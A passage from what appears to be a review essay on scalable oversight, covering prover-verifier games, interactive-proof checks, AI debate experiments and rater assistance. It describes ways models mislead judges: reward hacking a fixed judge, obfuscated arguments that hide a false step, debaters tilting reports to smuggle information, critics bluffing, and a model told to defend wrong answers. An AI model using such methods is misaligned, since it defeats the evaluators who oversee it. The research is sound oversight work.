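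On 1,024 school mathematics problems, their solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The first two figures should be almost the same, because the translator is rewarded in training for copying the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. The 22.3% probably exaggerates how much accuracy the ordinary game loses, because that prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have hurt it.

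They observe that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human study, so it remains unknown whether the translations are easier for people to check.

Kim and Lee's reward also conflicts with this view when the solver is wrong and a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer. The reward subtracts at most about 1.7 points from a translation that the verifier rates as more convincing than the average of four attempts, but always subtracts 2 from one rated as less convincing. The translator therefore scores higher by making a wrong answer more convincing than average than by making it less convincing, which is the opposite of what the view requires. Changing the penalty might be enough to fix this.

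### Other meanings of legibility

Researchers use "legible" for several different properties, and a clear explanation of a wrong answer would have many of them. Some researchers ask a person or an AI judge whether a text is readable and easy to follow. Others count words, repetitions or changes of direction.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ask whether a weaker model can use a stronger one's reasoning. They give the weaker model the start of a reasoning trace (the working a model writes before it answers), have it finish the problem, and repeat this with longer portions of the trace. Their score, transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy across these lengths. They include only traces that led to correct answers.

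Researchers collected 84,396 traces from twelve open models. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, ranked eleventh in transfer utility, and accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39 across the models. The pattern was loose, however. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both 70% accurate, ranked first and third.

Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether traces were correct. On competition mathematics, models with higher transfer utility produced traces whose errors a weak judge flagged more precisely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for natural ones. On graduate-level science questions, the relation disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because a small model can recheck a step in algebra but not a chemistry fact it never learned. These are correlations across about a dozen models, and no people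 took part.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, use a similar procedure for a different purpose. They cut a model's reasoning at a quarter, half and three quarters of its length, and have three other models continue from each point. The reward is the number of times these listeners reach the original model's answer, whether or not it is right. Sivakumaran and colleagues call the rewarded property faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning leads to the answer, and report that the text also becomes more legible, meaning clear and readable. When they trained on this reward alone, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points for one model and 2.2 for another, and they had to add separate training on correct answers to recover it.

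| Source | A text succeeds when | A clear case for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | A weaker judge accepts it if correct, and rejects wrong solutions from comparable models | Counts against the method if the judge accepts it |
| Roytburg and colleagues | A weaker model can finish from part of it and be right | Not scored |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Other models can finish from part of it and reach the same answer | Earns full reward |
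| Ratings of readability | A person or AI judge can follow it | Can score highly |

A clear argument for a wrong answer can be useful. If every listener can follow the reasoning to 75, someone who knows that Shawna's father is 45 can quickly find the mistaken step. But an evaluator who doesn't know the answer will follow the same reasoning to 75. So a developer who reports better legibility under one of the lower three definitions has not shown that evaluators make fewer mistakes.

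### Checks that a false claim would probably fail

Testing a judge against adversaries can show that the judge is unsound, but it cannot rule out a better adversary. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead obtain a guarantee for some tasks from the structure of the task. They consider a person who questions a model about a fixed claim and tests the details the model supplies.

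In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser first lists the J requirements that must hold for this to be true, such as that Lee's two sessions do not overlap. For each check, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule contains a clash, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, whatever the model says.

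In general, let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, which is 1 − 1/J here, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does the check properly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check, or when the budget of rounds runs out. They accept it once the values of q̄ for all the passed checks, multiplied together, come to no more than δ, the risk of error they are willing to take. Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds:

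P(accept a false claim) ≤ δ, whatever strategy the model uses, and

P(accept a true claim) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

Here K is the number of checks needed and a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply. These are soundness and completeness again, except that both allow for human mistakes.

Adding checks makes it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements, the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, and δ is 5%. Each pass is then such weak evidence that the organiser needs more than 300 in a row to accept the schedule. Even if the model always replies adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is 0.9 multiplied by itself more than 300 times, which is practically zero.

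A more powerful check changes this. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one direct multiplication, given the same total effort. Under their assumptions, the five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. For direct multiplication, the bounds are 6.2% and 94%, because a person is more likely to slip in a long calculation. If the targets are at most 5% and at least 90%, only the five checks meet them. This result depends on invented figures for how much effort each method takes, and direct multiplication would also meet the targets if its figure were halved.

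In this scheme, an explanation doesn't count as evidence. The person may ask for clarification, and the reply may suggest what to check next, but only passed checks bring the claim closer to acceptance. Clarity matters because it affects c. If the model lays the two schedule entries side by side, the organiser is less likely to misread them, and each passed check is stronger evidence. A hostile model could present accurate entries in a confusing layout, so c has to hold for the worst presentation. An average success rate from a user study would not establish that.

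Nobody has tested the scheme on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations between language models, but the verifier in them asked questions without running checks of this kind, so the bounds don't apply. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 graduate science questions, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged them. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

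The runs in which Sonnet simply tried to answer are more relevant to honest mistakes. On the science questions, Haiku accepted 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers without a change and 7 of its 47 wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions, it accepted 24 of 96 correct answers (25%) and 134 of 417 wrong ones (32%). The models and the form of the exchange were the same in both tests, but Haiku's acceptance was good evidence that an answer was correct only on the science questions. A developer who shows that a way of explaining helps only correct answers has therefore shown it only for questions of the difficulty tested.

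### What the approach requires

Kirchner and colleagues' method requires knowing which solutions are correct, both to train the verifier and to reward the two roles. A developer who knows this could reward correctness directly, without an evaluator. The method is therefore most useful if a model that learns to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers also writes them for problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that it does, but they trained on a single set of easy mathematics problems and did not test this.

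The task must also allow checking. A person can recognise a face without being able to say why, so training for checkable explanations is of little use there. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, personal preferences and contested judgements because these have no definite truth value. For a summary of a political dispute, someone must decide which summaries are wrong before the sneaky model can be told what to argue for, and that again raises the problem of saying who has full information.

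Finally, the adversary must be at least as able as the model that people want to trust. A judge who resists a weak deceiver may still accept a stronger policy's errors, and a sneaky model may fail only because it had too little training. Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement in tasks like scheduling, where the odds of catching an error do not depend on the model's skill. Elsewhere, a developer applying the test has to train a capable deceiver and keep improving it as the policy improves. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the judge sees one solution at a time and no one points out its flaw, whereas in debate the adversary argues before the same judge.

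## Whether an opponent keeps persuasion tied to the truth

In debate, two AI models argue against each other before a judge, and each is rewarded for convincing the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. A model is rewarded for winning whether or not its answer is true and whatever methods it uses, so debate makes models more truthful only if a true answer is easier to defend against an opponent than a false one.

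The size of the true side's advantage also matters. Suppose the debater with the true answer wins with probability p, and the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets nothing. A model that can choose its answer earns p on average by choosing the true one and 1 − p by choosing the false one, a difference of 2p − 1. If p is 0.9, the true answer earns 0.8 points more. If p is 0.55, it earns 0.1 more, and a rhetorical trick that won the false side five more debates in every hundred would erase that difference. If p is below 0.5, training would reward choosing the false answer. The value of p can also change during training, since both debaters get better at persuasion.

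Suppose an opponent criticises both explained proofs from the earlier example, where the evaluator rated the correct proof 8 and the wrong one 7. If the opponent finds the flaw in the wrong proof, that rating might drop to 3, while the correct proof might lose only a point. The gap would grow from 1 point to 4 without a ban on explanations.

### Arguments that neither side can fault

Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a model can prove that a set of constraints can all hold at once by producing an arrangement that meets them. Debate lets a judge check answers to much harder problems. As *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the result, a judge who hears enough rounds can certify the answer to any problem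 in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that this protocol works for debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how it can fail for ordinary ones, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a simple version. A debater breaks a false claim into smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and chooses them so that neither debater can feasibly work out which. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't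 say where the mistake is. With 20 sub-claims, a guess finds the false one 5% of the time. If the debater does the same thing at the next level, the opponent must guess correctly twice, which has a 1 in 400 chance. The judge sees a careful argument that the opponent can't fault, as it would if the argument were correct. The debater doesn't know where the error is either, so, as with the swapped limits, a judge who looked only for lies and pressure would find nothing.

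The first of three main replies, "doubly-efficient" debate, covers tasks with an explicit procedure that the debaters can carry out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version in which one debater reports its result for each step, and the other can stop the debate at any step it thinks is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. The opponent can follow the procedure too, so the first debater can't hide an error from it. But this method solves a more limited class of problems.

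In the second reply, the prover-estimator protocol, the opponent estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The debaters receive rewards in every round. The protocol works when small errors in the sub-claims would not overturn the conclusion. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, and honest debaters can still fail on a small fraction of them.

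Li and colleagues offer the third reply, which covers the same problems but gives a guarantee for each question. In their example, a debater, Alice, claims that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the correct papers in the field, two thirds by her count, support it. If there is no majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks one paper at random from those she counts as support, and his chance of catching a misdescribed one is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four. If Alice had instead claimed the support of 50 papers out of 99, one misdescribed paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let him object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses.

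When an argument has several levels, the chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With three levels, Bob catches a lie in one debate out of 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch it 95% of the time. By comparison, if each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking all of them across three levels would take almost a million checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses the judge only to answer questions.

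The new rules don't help much with a long proof, which is fragile because it fails if any step fails. If the opponent can spot the bad step, it doesn't need the rules. If neither debater can, the rules would reject a correct proof as well as a wrong one, unless the defender could restate the correct proof in a less fragile form. All these guarantees also depend on the judge answering the last small question correctly, which a theorem about debaters cannot establish.

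### One persuader or two

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested what happens to judges as models get better at persuading them. They used questions from QuALITY, as Wen and colleagues did, but their judges could not read the passages, which were science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Two models with access to the story debated two possible answers for three rounds, each defending one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model with access to the story defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge or a stand-in questioned it. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

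| Set-up | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human judges were 21 annotators whom the researchers had selected and trained. Model judges that could read the story themselves reached about 92% accuracy, so debate made up for most of what the other judges lost by not reading it.

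The researchers then made the models more persuasive without using information about which answers were correct. A model wrote several versions of each argument, and a second model that had not seen the story chose the most persuasive one. This made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer. Consultants improved more when they argued for the wrong answer, so their judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, which left consultants more room to improve on the wrong ones. Since the selection method was the same for debaters and consultants, this is good evidence that rewarding persuasion can make judges more or less accurate, depending on whether an opponent argues back.

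The judges' accuracy also depended on the quotation tool. When the researchers removed it, judges became less accurate in both set-ups, and Khan and colleagues expect that a debater without it could simply make up a story in which its answer is right. The tool would have caught the fake quotation in the earlier example before any opponent saw it. Judges did best when the models could give only quotations, because any prose helped the wrong side. This result is the most favourable to the view that any gain from presentation is an error. The researchers kept the prose because people find it more natural to read.

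Consultancy may also be an unfairly weak comparison. A model in ordinary training usually defends the answer it reached, whereas these consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The experiment involved no training, so it couldn't show what a model would learn over thousands of rounds.

### When the judge can see everything

An opponent who has read a story can help a judge who hasn't, but earlier studies found smaller gains from debate, or none, when judges could see all the material.

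Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates the successes from the failures. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, the model that wrote the answer also defended it. This is fairer than Khan and colleagues' version, because nobody told the model to defend an answer it thought wrong. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

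Debate improved the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly.

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the puzzles, the one-sided explanation in consultancy helped the judge recognise correct answers but also led it to accept more wrong ones. So a lone explainer mostly made the judge more inclined to accept answers, while the critic made it better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. By the distance measure, the critic reduced overestimation without adding much underestimation. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was too suspicious to begin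 with, and its biggest change was that it accepted more correct answers.

Debate failed in two of the five pairings, and in both the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when a critic was present. Among its correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairings, the researchers treat these conditions for failure as a hypothesis. The gain from debate also depended on the instructions, and for one pairing it was 14.0 points under one prompt and 7.3 under a simpler one.

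Letting the models reply to each other after their opening statements made almost no difference, as the judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers either way. The results are therefore evidence that an independent critic helps, but much weaker evidence for the step-by-step narrowing of disagreement that the theory relies on.

### Training a model by debate

None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and problems like those in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate,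 the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution and received the remaining share as its reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure results.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to persuade the judge in ways that had little to do with mathematics, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate versus 72.6% for the baseline. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

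Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the debate run may have had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. However, when the researchers played earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, the results had largely settled by about 40% of the way through training, so more of the same training might not have changed much.

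One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution, and it learned to attack everything. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer critiques. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They mention a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic won with spurious objections.

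Results got worse when the judge was weakened so that it could not reason before voting and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, and the critic won largely by bluffing. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with the normal judge. The extra round helped here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' test, perhaps because the weakened judge could do little checking of its own.

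Kenton and colleagues also used the known answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was. Other training had shown that the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly, and this was the harder task even in mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as RLHF usually does, did not replace the critic, because it let the model exploit the judge faster than the baseline did.

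The comparison with an answer key was possible because every problem had one right answer. If the task were to summarize a political dispute, the critic could find something to attack in any summary, and it is unclear what would make its attacks more effective against bad summaries than against good ones.

### Judges with beliefs and habits

People who rate answers often have opinions about the subject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, picked ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. They recruited participants so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements about the topic, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

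Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The study split its 507 participants across five conditions, and the percentages suggest that about 90 people judged a debate and 80 a consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more to gain, and its lead of about nine points afterwards could easily be chance with groups of this size. The clearest finding is that people who read a debate improved on their own first answers.

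Even so, judges' accuracy of 57.6% gives debaters little incentive to choose the true side. By the earlier arithmetic, doing so would earn them only about 0.15 points more than choosing the false side, compared with 0.76 if judges were right 88% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' were. When the researchers took confidence-weighted votes among people who had read the debates, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

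Results for model judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a belief in its instructions, debate tended to strengthen that belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among copies with a false one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with planted beliefs improved by 7 and 10 points. A developer can't assume that a model will make a good judge because people did.

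An alternative to the contest is for both sides to work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can verify. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes this approach on the grounds that adversarial persuasion demands a capable judge, and reports an average gain of 12.9% in judge accuracy.

Rhetorical devices can sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical device: an early anchor for the reader's judgement, a logical fallacy, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side that used the device, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval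 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four devices had a significant effect alone. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the true side won 7.6 points more often than chance. If the effect carried over to those debates, a shift of this size towards the false side would more than cancel that advantage.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about debate. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the sample favors effective devices. They also rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so the opponent never replied to the fallacy or the jargon. The experiment therefore measures how susceptible judges are, not whether an opponent who noticed the device could have undone its effect. Pointing out the device might help, since the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone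 else. But people who notice manipulation may simply be better judges.

People were also right more often when the true side spoke first, 63% of the time compared with 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. With so few stories, the ones where it spoke first may just have been easier.

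### Correct verdicts and how debaters win them

These experiments support different views depending on what they measure. Kenton and colleagues' critic succeeded in that the judge's verdicts stayed closer to the truth. Someone who evaluates persuasion by its methods would rate the critic lower, because it attacked correct solutions and bluffed when the judge was weak. Both assessments can be right, because the solver still had to withstand the attacks, and the easiest way to do so on these problems was usually to solve them correctly. In debate, one model's bad conduct can improve the signal that trains the other, so long as the judge sees through most of it.

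A stricter version of the means view would ask for honest debaters as well as accurate verdicts, but Holland and colleagues argue that even this is not enough. In the doubly-efficient protocol, the judge accepts a debater's report on a step if it is close enough to the right value. A debater can therefore tilt every report slightly in one direction, within that tolerance, and still win. The paper proves that the tilts can carry information about some other question, and that the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. McKenna's historian does much the same by choosing among true facts. Holland and colleagues suggest checking the reports over several rounds for a persistent lean, which limits such tilting but doesn't eliminate it. Nobody has tested this mathematical model with people, but it describes something that a developer who tracked only verdicts would miss.

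Khan and colleagues come closest to testing the fourth view, that a way of explaining must fail for wrong answers. They applied the same pressure to both sides and found that it helped the side defending the correct answer more, but only when an opponent was present and software checked the evidence. The result is about the set-up rather than a style of writing, and the same arguments that informed judges in debate might have misled them in a consultancy.

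An opponent also has to know something that the judge doesn't. Most accounts of debate assume that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. An earlier experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated lying from being wrong. It asked four models for their opinions on 145 moral and contested questions, then had them debate before a model judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended their stated beliefs. That supports the assumption, but the questions had no agreed answers, so the advantage came from belief. A model that sincerely held a false belief would presumably have the same advantage.

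Developers often train both debaters from one model, as Kenton and colleagues did. If that model has a blind spot, the critic shares it and can't earn a reward for an objection it doesn't think of. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

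## Whether help for raters sharpens judgement or only raises agreement

In rater assistance, a developer gives the evaluator a second model as an assistant, whereas debate sets an opponent against the policy. The assistant supplies material for the evaluator to use while judging an answer, such as a critique that points to possible flaws, quotations from the web, or its own verdict with reasons.

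Developers who give raters a model's help assume that text written by a model can improve a rating, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any gain from presentation is an error. Suppose an assistant explains to the evaluator why the seventh step of a terse, correct proof holds, and the rating rises from 5 to 8. If that counts as help, the same explanation should count as help when the policy writes it. A supporter of the strict view can answer that the policy is rewarded for a higher rating and the assistant isn't, which is a good reason to trust the assistant more. But an evaluator can also agree with an assistant because it sounds sure, and then the rating changes without any improvement in the evaluator's judgement.

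### Critics that look for flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People found about 50% more flaws when they could see the critiques. When someone had written a summary to mislead, people who saw the critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

The method assumes that judging the help is easier than judging the answer. For instance, confirming a bug in a program takes less work than finding it. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the story takes place in a video game. A reader can quickly confirm this by finding the name "Minecraft Steve" in the passage.

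A critic is useful only if it mentions the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they found no clear evidence that the models' ability to write critiques was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The models may therefore have recognised flaws that they didn't mention.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic of computer code. Because CriticGPT is also trained on human ratings, its raters could be swayed by a confident style or an obscure claim that they can't check. To guard against this, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them. When the contractors then rated critiques of those programs, they knew at least one bug that a good critique had to mention.

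CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person to reject correct code. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments, so they were not just agreeing with it. However, the experiment scored the critiques that people wrote, not the ratings they would have given the code.

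### Quotations, reasons and verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured the ratings themselves and compared different kinds of help. Their raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each of 1,918 sentences, the correct verdict was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They defined the assistant's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

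The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical rater without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. The experiments with help concentrated on these sentences, where people could improve on the assistant's judgement. Of ten separate groups of about 72 people, one had no help, and each of the others saw a different part of the assistant's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

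| Help shown | Raters' accuracy overall | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts (debate) | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

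The 45% figure is an estimate calculated from the others, but the drop was highly significant. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did much better than unassisted raters when the verdict was right and much worse when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the small gain in overall accuracy could easily be chance. Showing raters the verdict and the assistant's confidence without its reasoning also made them less accurate when the verdict was wrong.

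Only the selected quotations both helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have found good evidence even for sentences it misjudged. A rater who saw only the quotations could use that evidence without repeating the assistant's mistake.

Search results alone and debate made no significant difference in either case. Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored both. That seems doubtful for the search results, since raters who saw only those spent the longest on each sentence. The test of debate was weak, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and raters had to read twice as much text as in any other group.

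The way the reasoning was selected may have made it more harmful. For each sentence, raters saw one of the outputs that gave the most common verdict, chosen because it scored highest on a reward model trained on people's preferences between such outputs. When the verdict was wrong, raters therefore saw the most appealing available case for it.

The researchers offered some raters double pay if they judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly. Among unassisted raters, this raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Even with this offer, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters, so carelessness doesn't fully explain their errors.

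In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved at the task. Their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was 74.1% without help, and the quotations no longer improved it. Showing them everything, including the assistant's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Help that informs beginners may therefore do nothing for more skilled raters, or make them less accurate.

This also affects the paper's most prominent result. Using the assistant's verdict for confident cases and a vote among raters with quotations for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But many of the raters with quotations may have taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain some of the gain. In the later round, the figures were 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

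### Two suggested answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested help on a wider range of questions, including science problems, reading comprehension and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. The help came from GPT-5-mini, which gave its two most likely answers to each question and a short explanation of each. The analysis covers 122 questions on which the model had low confidence.

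People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. On the 46 questions the model got right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance. People chose one of the model's two suggestions in 77% of cases when the model was right and in 61% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, those who chose a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time (the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct), compared with 28.9% for those who rejected both.

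But the help did not make people worse on the questions the model got wrong. Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only when help lowers accuracy below that of unassisted raters, and by that test there was none here. They also praised the same pattern in the quotations, where help brought a clear gain when the model was right and a small, uncertain one when it was wrong. The two interpretations differ partly because the questions here were hard. People without help got fewer than one in five of them right, so bad advice could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. On Jain and colleagues' sentences, unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time when the assistant was wrong, so a wrong verdict could lower accuracy much more.

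### Making people think before they accept

If evaluators accept advice too readily, a developer could make them stop and think first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people, who reviewed plans and drafts that an AI model had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind one step of the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

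People who had to identify an assumption accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who saw no question. The paper's claim that asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance therefore depends on a comparison with another prompt, which may have been a bad one.

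A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between tasks, conflicts with the simple averages. In it, the odds of a correct assessment were 55% lower for people asked about assumptions than for people who saw no question, and the order of the four groups is the exact reverse of their order in the averages. The tasks with faulty plans, which had the lower accuracy in the averages, also come out as the easier ones. We would expect this reversal if the analysis had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case it would favour the question about assumptions. But the paper presents the figures as accuracy, and the experiment can't show that the question helped until someone explains the conflict.

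Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, but people who answered it accepted more faulty plans. A developer who chose a form of help by asking evaluators which one they liked might pick the wrong one.

### Something to check

The main design choice is whether the help gives evaluators something to check or a verdict to adopt. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions when they let people verify the advice, and that for a single decision this matters more than whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

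In the proof where the policy mistakenly swapped two limits, an assistant could say that the proof is wrong and that it is 90% confident, but the evaluator could then only believe it or ignore it. If the assistant instead quotes the line with the swap and states the condition under which a swap is allowed, the evaluator only has to check whether that condition holds, and has a chance to notice if the assistant is mistaken.

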